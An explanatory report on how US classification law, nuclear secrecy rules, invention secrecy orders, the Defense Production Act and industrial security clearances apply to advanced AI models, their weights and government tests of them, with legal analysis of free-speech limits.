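# Classifying Advanced AI: Industrial Security, Special Access Programs, Secrecy and Declassification

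## What classification covers, and what an AI model consists of

Governments classify information by marking it as secret, because its disclosure would damage national security, and limiting who may see it. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which cover war plans, intelligence sources and weapon designs, among other things. The system also applies to companies when they do secret work for the government. Artificial intelligence fits into this system awkwardly. Private firms build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) and sell the public access to them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use the same models for secret work, test them in secret, and keep rival states from copying them.

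In May 2026 the US Defense Department (also calling itself the War Department since 2025) made agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their products are to run in the department's Impact Level 6 environments, which are for data up to Secret, and its Impact Level 7 environments, which are for more sensitive data.

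Suppose an analyst on the secret network asks one of these products, a language model that its maker also sells to the public, to summarize a stack of intelligence reports. The reports are secret, and so is the summary, since it restates them. The question may be secret too if it reveals what the analyst is looking for. Whoever holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training, can run and alter the model. If the same weights serve the company's paying customers, they are a trade secret but may never have been classified. The status of the copy on the secret network is less clear. Under ordinary security practice, a disk from a Secret system counts as Secret until someone reviews it, so a technician could not just carry that copy out, even if an identical one sits in a commercial data center. The department announced the agreement in a press release, but which office uses the model,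 and for what, may well be secret.

### Information, people and programs

Classification applies to information. A clearance applies to a person or a company, and is a finding that the holder may have access to classified information. A special access program applies to an activity, and limits access more tightly than is normal for the classification level. "A classified AI system" can therefore mean a model with secret weights, an ordinary model on a secret network, a model that only cleared staff may access, or a project whose name alone is secret. Arguments about whether the government should "classify AI" often switch between these meanings.

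To read classified information, a person must have both a clearance at the right level and a "need to know." Someone in government must determine that the person requires that particular information for an authorized government task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who keeps the model running is not entitled to read an analyst's questions to it unless the work requires it.

Official guidance on AI follows the same logic. On March 30, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives, which oversees the classification system, issued a notice on using classified information with AI (ISOO 2026). The office conceded at the start that adoption often outpaces guidance. By its own summary, the notice concerns how agencies handle protected information when they use AI tools. That treats a model mainly as a place where secrets may end up, and whether the model is itself a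 secret is a separate question.

### Who decides, and at what level

The American rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets out the classification levels, the officials who may apply them and the grounds they may use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* (2026) describes a system that rests almost entirely on executive order rather than acts of Congress, the most notable exception being nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. A president could therefore replace the rules by signing a new order, so it is worth checking that Executive Order 13526 is still in force.

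As of early December 2026, Executive Order 13526 still appears to govern classification. The latest explicit statement is from August, when ISOO's director, Michael D. Thomas, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the classification rules. Later evidence is indirect. ISOO's list of notices, which runs to November 4, contains no sign of a successor, and ISOO had not announced one on its blog by December 2.

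The three levels differ only in how much damage to national security an official can reasonably expect from disclosure. The official may mark information Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. No scale separates "serious" from "exceptionally grave", and the Knight First Amendment Institute complains that agencies routinely disagree, with the State Department clearing a document that the CIA then insists on keeping secret. Under the order, officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, and should use the lower level if there is significant doubt about which level applies.

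Damage alone is not enough. Three other conditions have to hold:

- An original classification authority, meaning an official with the power to decide for the first time that information is classified, makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government. For a model that a company built with its own money this condition is the hard one.
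- The information falls into one of eight categories. The likeliest for AI are military plans and weapons systems, intelligence methods and cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.

Few people hold this power. It belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026) describes a notice to industry in which the Air Force put the number of such officials in the hundreds and admitted to high error rates and frequent overclassification.

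Everyone else who marks a document is doing derivative classification. They copy, extract or summarize something already classified, or follow a security classification guide, which lists which facts about a program are classified, at what level and for how long. They apply the existing classification to the new text and make no new judgment about damage. Suppose a guide set the classification at Secret for the rate at which a given model breaks into a given type of government network. Every analyst and contractor who later wrote that rate down would have to mark the page Secret, whatever they thought of the danger.

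Nearly all classification decisions are derivative. For 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or roughly 840 to one. ISOO stopped publishing these counts because the agencies' data were so poor, so the ratio is reliable only to about an order of magnitude. Language models will probably raise the ratio, because summarizing classified documents is derivative classification by definition, and a model on a secret network can do it continuously.

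A summary can be classified even when each fact in it is unclassified, if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification and that no single fact reveals. A month's log of the unclassified questions that a headquarters' staff asked a chatbot might qualify, because it could show what the staff was worried about.

A large body of material below Confidential is controlled unclassified information. Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026) defines this as information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that needs safeguarding or limits on circulation but is not classified. Contractors often struggle to tell which information qualifies. The results of a safety test that a company runs under a government contract could fall into this category, and the public might then wait as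 long for them as for a Secret document. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes draft Defense Department legislation that would let the defense secretary withhold such material from people who request it under public-access laws.

### What can be secret about a model

A model is more like a factory than a document because it has many separate secrets, and different people would want each one. The table covers both the secrets a company keeps for commercial reasons and those a government classifies.

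| What may be secret | Who would gain from learning it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A rival state or company, which could run the model without paying to train it; criminals with enough hardware, who could remove its safeguards |
| Algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make a model cheaper to train or more capable) | Rivals with chips and engineers of their own |
| Training data | Competitors; foreign intelligence services, if the data are classified; people whose writing or records the developer used |
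| Test results | Attackers, who would learn what the model can do and which systems it found weak; the defenders of those systems |
| Safety findings | People looking for a way around the safeguards; other developers whose models share the fault |
| Incidents | Those harmed, regulators and other developers; attackers, while the flaw is open |
| Uses | An enemy, who could work out methods and targets; legislators and citizens who want to judge them |
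| Existence | Rivals, who would learn that such a capability is within reach; anyone responsible for preparing for it |

The components people most often confuse are weights and algorithmic secrets. Stolen weights give a thief one model, which soon becomes outdated, while stolen algorithmic secrets can be used in every later model, but only by someone who already has the means to train one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly distinguish the engineering of models from the scientific discoveries behind them. They propose that the government control the engineering through licensing and the discoveries through classification.

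Nuclear history shows how much one finding can be worth. American scientists voluntarily withheld a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The secret was valuable because Germany had physicists and a program that could have used the correct number. Similarly, a training method today would be worth most to the few organizations that are nearly able to find it themselves, which are also the most likely to find it anyway.

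Governments can guard weights without classifying them. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to protect frontier models and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries. The weights of an open-weight model can't be kept secret because anyone may download them, but a government could still keep its own uses and tests of the model secret.

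When test results are classified, it matters which part is secret. In June 2026 a US official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during an exercise with intelligence agencies, but added that finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on June 11: "This tool broke into almost all of our classified systems." He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency responsible for signals intelligence. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports both accounts and notes that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. A list of the flaws would greatly help an attacker. Knowing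 whether the model broke in or only found weak points would help an attacker much less, but it is what a legislator or a bank would most want to know, and the public cannot tell which account is right.

Safety findings and incidents raise a further problem, because officials can have both lawful and unlawful reasons to classify the same report. Executive Order 13526 forbids them to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. It also forbids them to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. But they may lawfully classify system vulnerabilities, and a report on a serious AI incident will usually both describe a vulnerability and embarrass somebody. An outsider who cannot read the report cannot tell which reason led officials to classify it.

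### Three situations to keep apart

The eight-company agreements are an example of *an unclassified commercial model running on a classified network*. This arrangement is becoming more common. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* (2026), models from major providers were already used in classified settings by March 2026, for tasks that included analyzing targets in Iran. The models read classified material and answered questions about it, but were not trained on it.

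*A classified government test of a commercial model* is a different case because the government classifies the test rather than the model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 told agencies to build a benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The benchmarking process is classified, and the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models", which remain commercial products. Participation is voluntary, and by its own terms the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026). Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that a company would presumably learn its own score while the public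 would not, and possibly neither would those of the model's developers who lack clearances. As of August 3, 2026, the White House had finished the voluntary framework for these evaluations but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

The government can limit a model's release without classifying the model. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company switched them off for everyone. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Gold describes the Anthropic order as an export control measure and the OpenAI limit as a request. Neither report describes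 an official marking a model Secret.

In the strict sense, *a classified model* is one whose weights are themselves classified information. A model would most likely become classified through its training data. The Decoder, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported in March 2026 that the Defense Department was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Each company would train a copy of its model in an accredited data center. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would have access only rarely and with clearances. Trials on unclassified data would come first. Training on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would leave traces of them in the weights, and someone who stole the weights might be able to extract that information. Officials would therefore have good reason to treat the copy as classified,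 even while the commercial original stayed on sale.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any government classifying a commercial frontier model as such. The lack of a record is weaker evidence that this hasn't happened than it would be for most government actions, because a government can also classify a model's existence.

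## Whether a government can classify a model that a company built

An American official who wanted to mark a company's model Secret could easily meet most of the conditions in Executive Order 13526. A model that finds flaws in government networks fits the category for vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, and the official could readily describe the damage a thief could do with the weights. But the government must also own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. A model that a company trains with its own money, for its own customers, appears not to meet this condition.

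### The government control test

The limit appears twice in Obama's order, as one of the conditions for classifying information and as part of the definition of "information." A private company's training method therefore does not count as "information" under the order, however dangerous it may be.

The condition about ownership and control also applies when officials classify a revealing compilation of unclassified facts, because the order defines a compilation as a collection of items of information. Officials therefore can't classify a model that a company trained on the public web by arguing that it is a compilation of millions of harmless documents. That argument could work for a model that an agency trained on its own unclassified files.

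The classification order does not define control, which is a less clear idea than ownership. On a narrow reading, the government controls information when it has the right to decide who sees it, as it does with a study that a contractor keeps in a safe on the government's behalf. On a broad reading, the government controls whatever it can regulate, so the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models would have been enough to let officials classify them. But the government also regulates medicines, aircraft and banking software, so under the broad reading the condition would exclude almost nothing. Agency lawyers would probably settle on something close to the narrow reading. A company could not easily get a court to decide the question, because the classification order gives private parties no legally enforceable rights.

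On the narrow reading, having a copy of a model does not give the government control of it either. When the Defense Department runs a commercial model on a secret network, it controls the disk and everything its analysts type, but the maker still decides who else may have the weights. The department could gain control over that decision by buying the weights outright. This would be expensive but legally simple, and it is probably the most straightforward way to classify an existing private model.

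A company might itself think that a discovery should be secret. Under the order, a contractor, licensee or grantee that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Suppose engineers at a company with a defense contract found a way to make a model break a widely used cipher. The company could send the method to the agency, but the agency could classify it only if it met the control test. That would be easy to show if the engineers were working under the contract, and hard if they were working on a consumer product.

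A president could sign a new order without the control test, but it would not achieve much by itself. The present order's sanctions include reprimand, suspension without pay, removal and loss of access to classified information. They apply to government staff, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so they would not affect a company with no such tie to the government. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. If a president declared a company's weights secret by order alone, the company would likewise object that Congress had not authorized it.

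Even when the government controls the information, an official may not classify it to hide error or restrain competition. These bans depend on the official's purpose, not on the effect. Classifying one company's model would almost certainly help its rivals, which is permissible if the official's aim was to protect a network but forbidden if it was to favor the rivals. Outsiders could not tell the two decisions apart. Only authorized holders of the information may challenge its classification, first within the agency and then before an interagency panel, so the company's uncleared engineers could not use this procedure.

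The protection for basic scientific research is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only research that is not clearly related to national security. Most people would call a paper on why large networks learn faster under some conditions basic research, but it might get little protection if its finding halved the cost of training a model that attacks power grids.

### Nuclear information and the SILEX case

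Congress has gone much further for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has removed from the category, and it applies regardless of who owns the data or who paid for it. Executive Order 13526 expressly does not override the Act, so the control test does not apply to Restricted Data.

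Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a student works it out alone. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson contrast this with ordinary classified information, which is "born in the open" and becomes secret only when an official acts. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

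The test case for companies is SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed it in the 1990s with money from an American enrichment company. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy determined that parts of the process were Restricted Data, although private parties had generated the information. This appears to be the only publicly known case in which the department has used the Atomic Energy Act to classify privately developed technology.

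SILEX is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Silex Systems had good reasons to accept the decision and did not challenge the government's power in court. The company wanted American partners and customers, and Australia had already signed an agreement with the United States about the technology in 1999. But SILEX does show that a company can keep developing a product when part of the technology is secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant based on the process in 2012. The owner of such a plant can sell enriched uranium without revealing the method, much as an AI company can sell a model's answers without releasing its weights.

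The Act doesn't cover AI in general. A model that designed a pathogen or emptied bank accounts could be as dangerous as many nuclear secrets, but its weights would not be Restricted Data. Mark and Scher regard the Act as a precedent for what Congress could do about AI research, not as a power the government already has.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Patent law contains a milder power over private work. Mark and Scher note that a 1917 statute already let the Commissioner of Patents keep some privately developed inventions secret. The modern law is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and it works as follows:

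- Someone applies for a patent. If the Patent and Trademark Office thinks that publication might harm national security, it shows the application to the defense agencies.
- If an agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and it withholds the patent.
- The order lasts for up to a year. It can be renewed a year at a time, without limit, if the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders issued in wartime or during a national emergency can run longer without renewal.
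- The applicant may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

An inventor who violates a secrecy order by disclosing an invention can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who obey may ask the agency that requested the order for compensation, for the harm that secrecy caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor may sue for the rest. The inventor therefore has to prove what the invention would have earned without the secrecy order.

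About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, up from about 5,100 in 2010. The government actively uses this power, but it would cover very little of what makes a frontier model valuable because it applies only when someone seeks a patent. Weights are not the kind of thing people patent. A company that regards a training method as a trade secret can avoid the procedure by not applying, so the law is most likely to affect companies that were willing to publish.

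### What the Defense Production Act could add

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defense. It doesn't authorize the government to classify anything, but it might let the government create the conditions that classification depends on, such as a contract to produce a model.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act's main section gives the president two kinds of power. He can put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do regularly, including for software. He can also require a company to accept a contract, and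 can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but has barely used it since.

Priority over other customers would get the government the same product sooner. A model built under a compelled contract would be produced for the government, and so would pass the control test, but the Act may not allow an order compelling one. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who reports that some agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for products they don't normally supply. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power explicitly. Commerce Department regulations also let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

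Rozenshtein thinks the government has a better case under the Act if it asks for an existing model on new terms, such as without usage restrictions, than if it asks the company to retrain the model, which looks much more like demanding a new product. This is a problem for a government that wants to classify the model, because an existing model that the company built for itself fails the control test. A new model built to meet the government's demand would pass, but the government has a weaker case for demanding one.

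The Act also lets the government collect information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used that power to require AI companies to report on their training, weights and adversarial test results. These reports could give officials a better idea of what to worry about, but Mark and Scher point out that a duty to report would not restrict the release of a model. They regard the Act as a tool for securing supplies and a poor fit for weights, which anyone who has them can copy for free.

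A threat can work even if no court rules on its legality. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped this one by the end of the week and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. The Act's future is also uncertain. Its temporary powers were due to lapse at the end of September 2026, but a stopgap law signed at the start of that month extended authorities for defense production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The stopgap law ends no later than December 11, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

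### Five hard cases

*A model trained on public data* is the normal commercial product, and the government has very little power to classify it. The company owns the weights and produced them for itself. They contain no Restricted Data unless the model has somehow learned nuclear secrets, there is usually no patent application, and a compelled contract would probably end in litigation. The government can classify its own uses of the model and its own findings about it. To classify the weights themselves, it would have to buy them or get a new law from Congress, and even a new law would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

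The position changes when the government has the same model tuned on classified data. Someone might extract secret reports from its weights, and the order treats recorded information in any medium as a document. The file of weights therefore looks like a derivatively classified document, which would have to stay classified for as long as the training source with the longest classification period. In an ordinary document, officials mark which paragraphs are classified. Nobody can do this for weights, because training spreads what the model learns across a very large number of them, so the whole file would have to take the highest classification level of anything in it.

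Anyone who had both the model's weights after classified training and the commercial original could subtract one from the other and recover the changes that the training made, so the government would have to protect those changes too. Engineers can make this easier by keeping the original weights unchanged and storing what the model learns in a small separate file, called an adapter. The government could then classify the adapter without classifying the company's product.

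*A model built under a government contract* passes the control test even if the company keeps the intellectual property, because producing it for the government is enough. To classify the model, an official must also describe how disclosure would damage national security, which would be hard to do for a chatbot that answers questions about army pensions. The main disputes would be about which methods the company brought to the contract. A method that the company developed earlier with its own money is still private, but one that its engineers discovered during the contract work may be classified. If the same team builds the commercial and military versions, the government may claim part of the company's next product unless the company can show when it developed each method and who paid.

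A *government test report on a commercial model* is the easiest of these to classify, because the government wrote it and it describes a system's capabilities. But the classification covers only the government's information, so the company can still run its own tests. Suppose a company finds that its model breaks into 40 percent of a set of simulated networks, and a government laboratory gets the same figure. The company may publish its figure, but the laboratory's stays Secret because only an authorized decision can declassify it. An employee who has read both reports would have to be careful to quote only the company's.

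Officials may not classify a bad result to spare the company, because the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment covers any person, organization or agency. If only a small part of a document is classified, they are supposed to put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable. For a test report, this would usually mean classifying the list of flaws and publishing the overall result. The addendum rule is sensible but leaves much to judgment, since an official can nearly always say that separating the two was not practicable.

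The hardest case is a commercial model that outputs nuclear weapon design information, because the law could make a private company's weights secret without a contract, a purchase or any decision to classify. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which gives instructions for building a bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. In their view, if the developer keeps the weights and can filter what users see, perhaps only the outputs are secret. If anyone can download the weights and retrieve the information, the weights themselves may have been secret since training put the information in them. They suggest that this might apply only to the weights responsible for the nuclear information, but those would be hard to separate for the same reason that nobody can mark a tuned model paragraph by paragraph.

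Criminal liability also depends on the company's state of mind. The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson think that prosecutors could use a developer's own warnings to show that it had reason to believe this, and they quote Anthropic's statement of October 2024 that its models were getting substantially closer to such risks. This would discourage companies from looking hard for nuclear dangers and reporting them honestly, because their reports could become evidence against them, while a careless competitor could plead ignorance.

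A developer also can't easily find out whether it has a problem, because the correct answers are secret and an uncleared engineer can't tell a working design from a plausible mistake. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for evaluating models, since private conversations with officials may suit a few large laboratories but not smaller developers. They note that the government can already subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs, and can ask a court for an injunction before a violation happens.

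Their conclusion that there is a "high chance" of liability is stronger than the evidence for it. Much nuclear physics is public or declassified, and a model that repeats it has communicated nothing secret. The claim that a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data rests largely on a single trial judge's ruling in a case about a magazine.

### Free speech and prior restraint

Marking something secret does not stop an outsider from publishing it. In 1971 the *New York Times* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. To stop publication, the government had to ask the courts for an order, and the Supreme Court refused. Such an order is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from that case, the government has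 to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A general appeal to national security would be unlikely to meet that test. The quoted words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, so a later court would have some freedom to set a different standard.

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the rare case that the government won, at least at first. Howard Morland, a writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, collected public material, and wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. A newspaper then published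 a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

Judge Warren's ruling helps both sides of a dispute over restricting AI research. It supports the idea that assembling public facts can create a secret, which is roughly what people fear a capable model might do. But Warren had an unusually strong factual basis, because nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb does. A government seeking an injunction against a paper on training methods would have to explain how the paper could lead to catastrophe through models that do not yet exist, built by people it can't name. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought there was no clear precedent for restraining speech because of speculative risks, even existential ones. A demonstrated method for disabling a particular power grid would give the government a much better case than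 a general warning about superintelligence.

Courts have hardly tested the constitutional basis of "born secret" in the nearly half a century since *The Progressive*, because the government often prefers not to prosecute leaks. A trial may confirm that leaked information is genuine and reveal more of it, so agencies tend to handle leaks administratively. Even when prosecutors bring a case involving nuclear secrets, they tend to use a law other than the Atomic Energy Act. In 2008 they charged Ben-Ami Kadish under the espionage laws, although the documents he was accused of passing to Israel included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

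*Bernstein v. Department of State* concerned an encryption program called Snuffle, which Daniel Bernstein had written as an academic project. He wanted to publish a paper describing it and its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The government classed encryption software as a munition and required a license. Bernstein argued that this was a prior restraint on his speech, and a federal district court agreed in 1996 that his source code was protected speech. A panel of the appeals court also ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules on cryptography before the rehearing. Later courts can use the reasoning in these rulings, but they don't have to follow it.

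### Would classifying AI research need a new law?

Mark and Scher believe an agency would need clear permission from Congress to classify private AI research, at least when the government neither funds nor controls it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect such permission before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. AI would surely qualify, since private investment in it passed 100 billion dollars in 2024, and Mark and Scher find no existing statute that clearly allows an agency to classify private AI research. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. Mark and Scher's argument has since become stronger. Rozenshtein reports that the Supreme Court used the major questions doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, so citing an emergency or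 foreign policy may not exempt the government from the doctrine.

A new law would also have to let the agency move quickly. According to Mark and Scher, ordinary procedure can take up to 90 days for the White House budget office to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days or more for public comment, and up to another 90 days for review of the final version. If the agency needed to collect the same information from ten or more companies, the preparatory steps they list add up to 208 days, followed by another 60 for the budget office. There are exceptions for military matters and emergencies, and Mark and Scher want Congress to write broader ones into the law. An official can make an ordinary classification decision in an afternoon, without any of these steps. They would apply here because the agency would be imposing duties on private companies.

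Even if Congress authorized the government to classify private research, the constitutional problem would remain. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which they review most strictly. A requirement to license the release of models would be more likely to survive in court. A licensing system can survive if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government has to justify each refusal. The existing classification system would not easily meet those requirements, since the executive order gives outsiders no enforceable rights and its standard for damage is vague. If Congress extended classification to private research, it would probably have to let researchers contest decisions before a judge who could see the evidence.

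Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably covers algorithms but not weights. They consider algorithms a form of communication because people write them, teach them in university courses and argue about them. Weights are trillions of numbers that nobody reads and that serve as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and they read the *Bernstein* panel as having refused to protect object code.

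The legal support for this is weak. The panel appears to have left the question of object code open, and the court withdrew the opinion. Mark and Scher also cite other appeals courts, which have treated code as both functional and expressive and have asked which aspect a regulation targets. That approach does not clearly separate one kind of file from the other.

The argument that weights aren't speech because nobody discusses them number by number would also apply to a recorded song. Nobody discusses the numbers in a music file, which are instructions to a machine, but a ban on distributing the song would plainly restrict speech. Mark and Scher could answer that a listener hears the song the musician meant to convey, whereas a developer doesn't choose what its model will say to each user. This is a better argument than the one about readability. But they also think the First Amendment probably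 protects the text people produce with language models, as an amplified form of the user's own speech. If so, a ban on a model could burden its users' speech even if the weights themselves aren't speech.

Researchers also use weights to communicate. A scientist who claims to have removed a dangerous ability from a model may release the weights so that others can check the claim more easily than they could from a description of the method. A court that looked at how people use the file, as the district court did with Snuffle, might well protect that release but let the government restrict the sale of the same file as a product.

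The distinction still seems to predict correctly which rules would survive in court. A judge is more likely to uphold a narrow restriction on releasing the weights of a model with a demonstrated capability for attacks than a ban on a paper, because the government can point to what the weights do when someone runs them. The main obstacle to classifying weights is therefore the lack of a law that covers privately owned weights. A law on algorithms, which stay useful to a thief for longer, would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

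The strength of a First Amendment challenge would depend largely on who brought it. The large AI companies already keep their best methods secret, and a company that never meant to publish has little speech to defend. These companies might object to losing control of their staff and customers, but on other grounds. Such a challenge would more likely come from a university researcher, a developer of open-weight models, or a former engineer at one of the companies who wanted to describe her work there.

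## What a developer must do to hold classified work

The government has little power to make a company's model secret against the company's will, but it can set terms for a company that wants classified work. It does so through the National Industrial Security Program, under which it clears companies and then inspects them. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the online text of 32 CFR Part 117, covers every company or university that an executive agency gives access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, oversees most of them.

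A hypothetical AI developer in San Francisco has 1,500 staff, 600 of whom are not US citizens. A sovereign wealth fund in the Gulf owns 8 percent of its voting stock and has no seat on the board. A Japanese corporation owns 20 percent and has one seat. The company's main model runs in rented data centers in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. The Defense Department wants to use the model on a secret network.

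### Sponsorship and the managers' clearances

The company needs a facility clearance but can't apply for one itself. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires the access. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage. Many sponsors get the paperwork wrong. According to a recruiters' guide, *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, DCSA was rejecting 53 percent of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of initial clearance packages in March 2023.

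The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Three of its people must hold clearances: a senior manager with final authority over the facility, a security officer, and an official responsible for insider threats. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. If the chief executive were Canadian, the company would have to give someone else final authority over the classified work, most likely by setting up a subsidiary with its own head. DCSA assesses a parent and a subsidiary separately and may decide that the parent needs no clearance. If the parent does need one, its clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

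The company's clearance can't become final until those managers have theirs, although DCSA may grant an interim one. ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA's latest averages for people in industry, from start to decision, are 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a first Secret one. Officials now spend longer deciding a case than investigating it; for Top Secret, the investigation takes 97 days and the decision 126.

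Other official figures are much lower because they leave out the slowest 10 percent of cases, and some cover only the investigation. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives 57 days for Top Secret investigations and 44 for Secret in the second quarter of fiscal 2026. The council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gives 205 and 92 days for the whole process across government. People with foreign relatives or long periods abroad probably make up much of the excluded tenth, and an AI company employs many of them, so the full averages are the better guide here and may even be too low. None of the figures is exact. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found inaccurate and incomplete clearance statistics when it checked those for the third quarter of fiscal 2024.

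### Foreign owners

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The company reports its foreign ties on a questionnaire, Standard Form 328. Officials then weigh factors including the size of each stake, any ownership by a foreign government, the sensitivity of the work and the record of espionage against the United States. If they find a problem, the company cannot access classified information until it accepts a remedy. The table is based on the regulation and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

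| Remedy | Foreign owner's position | What the company must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes for a board seat | The board names the shareholder, certifies that it will have no access to classified information, and repeats the certification every year |
| Security control agreement | A board seat, but no effective control | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director; there are no limits on what the company may see |
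| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | The owner keeps a minority of board seats; Top Secret and certain other especially sensitive information may require a finding that access serves the national interest |
| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Three cleared citizens with no previous ties to the company or its owner vote the foreign stock; there are no limits on what the company may see |
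| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | As under a proxy agreement, except that the trustees also take legal title to the stock |

The imagined company would probably use a board resolution to deal with the Gulf fund and a security control agreement to deal with the Japanese corporation. DCSA's example of a case for a security control agreement is a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent of a company and can appoint a director. Neither remedy would greatly change how the imagined company runs.

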